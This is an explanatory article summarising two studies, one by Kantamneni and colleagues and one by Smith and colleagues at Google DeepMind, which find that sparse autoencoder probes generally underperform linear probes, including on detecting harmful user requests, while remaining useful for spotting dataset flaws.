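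Making the SAE classifiers available did not improve performance overall. With plenty of data, the procedure chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE classifiers to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, because a classifier using a few meaningful latents should overfit less than one using thousands of activation entries. They found no advantage in any of these cases.

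An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. In their main tests, which used only the activations at the last token, SAE classifiers outperformed the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text but the other methods were still limited to the last token. A fairer baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token, reduced it to 8.7%.

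The SAE classifiers also often did worse when the texts changed. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase for "living room". Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but broader than the concept the latent represents.

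Better reconstruction did not solve the problem either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same team, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones.

### Google DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues got similar results on a task that matters for safety, detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. They trained classifiers on one collection of requests and tested them on others that differed in source and style. A linear classifier on the activations was almost perfect on both requests like those in training and the new ones. Classifiers based on a single latent were clearly worse. Classifiers based on about 20 latents did well on requests like those in training but less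 well on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. The ordinary linear classifier can recover the information from the original activations, so the SAE must be losing some of it. The loss is so small on familiar requests that an evaluation limited to those would miss it.

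These results don't show that the latents are unreal. Smith and colleagues suggest other explanations for the SAE's poor performance. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also have good latents for misleading patterns in the training data, in which case training the classifier wouldn't favor the right latents over the wrong ones. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even the model's true features might give a classifier only a small advantage.

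Doing well on a practical task wouldn't prove that latents are model features either. Both teams found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in datasets. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' data, for example, one of the best latents for separating harmless requests from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a classifier could have relied on that difference instead of the purpose of the request.

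Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression to find similar flaws in data by looking at the texts it scored highest, so SAEs aren't essential for this. Smith and colleagues add that researchers could use an SAE trained on one language model to check data intended for another, because the flaws are in the data. An SAE can therefore be useful because its latents describe the text well, whether or not the model uses them.
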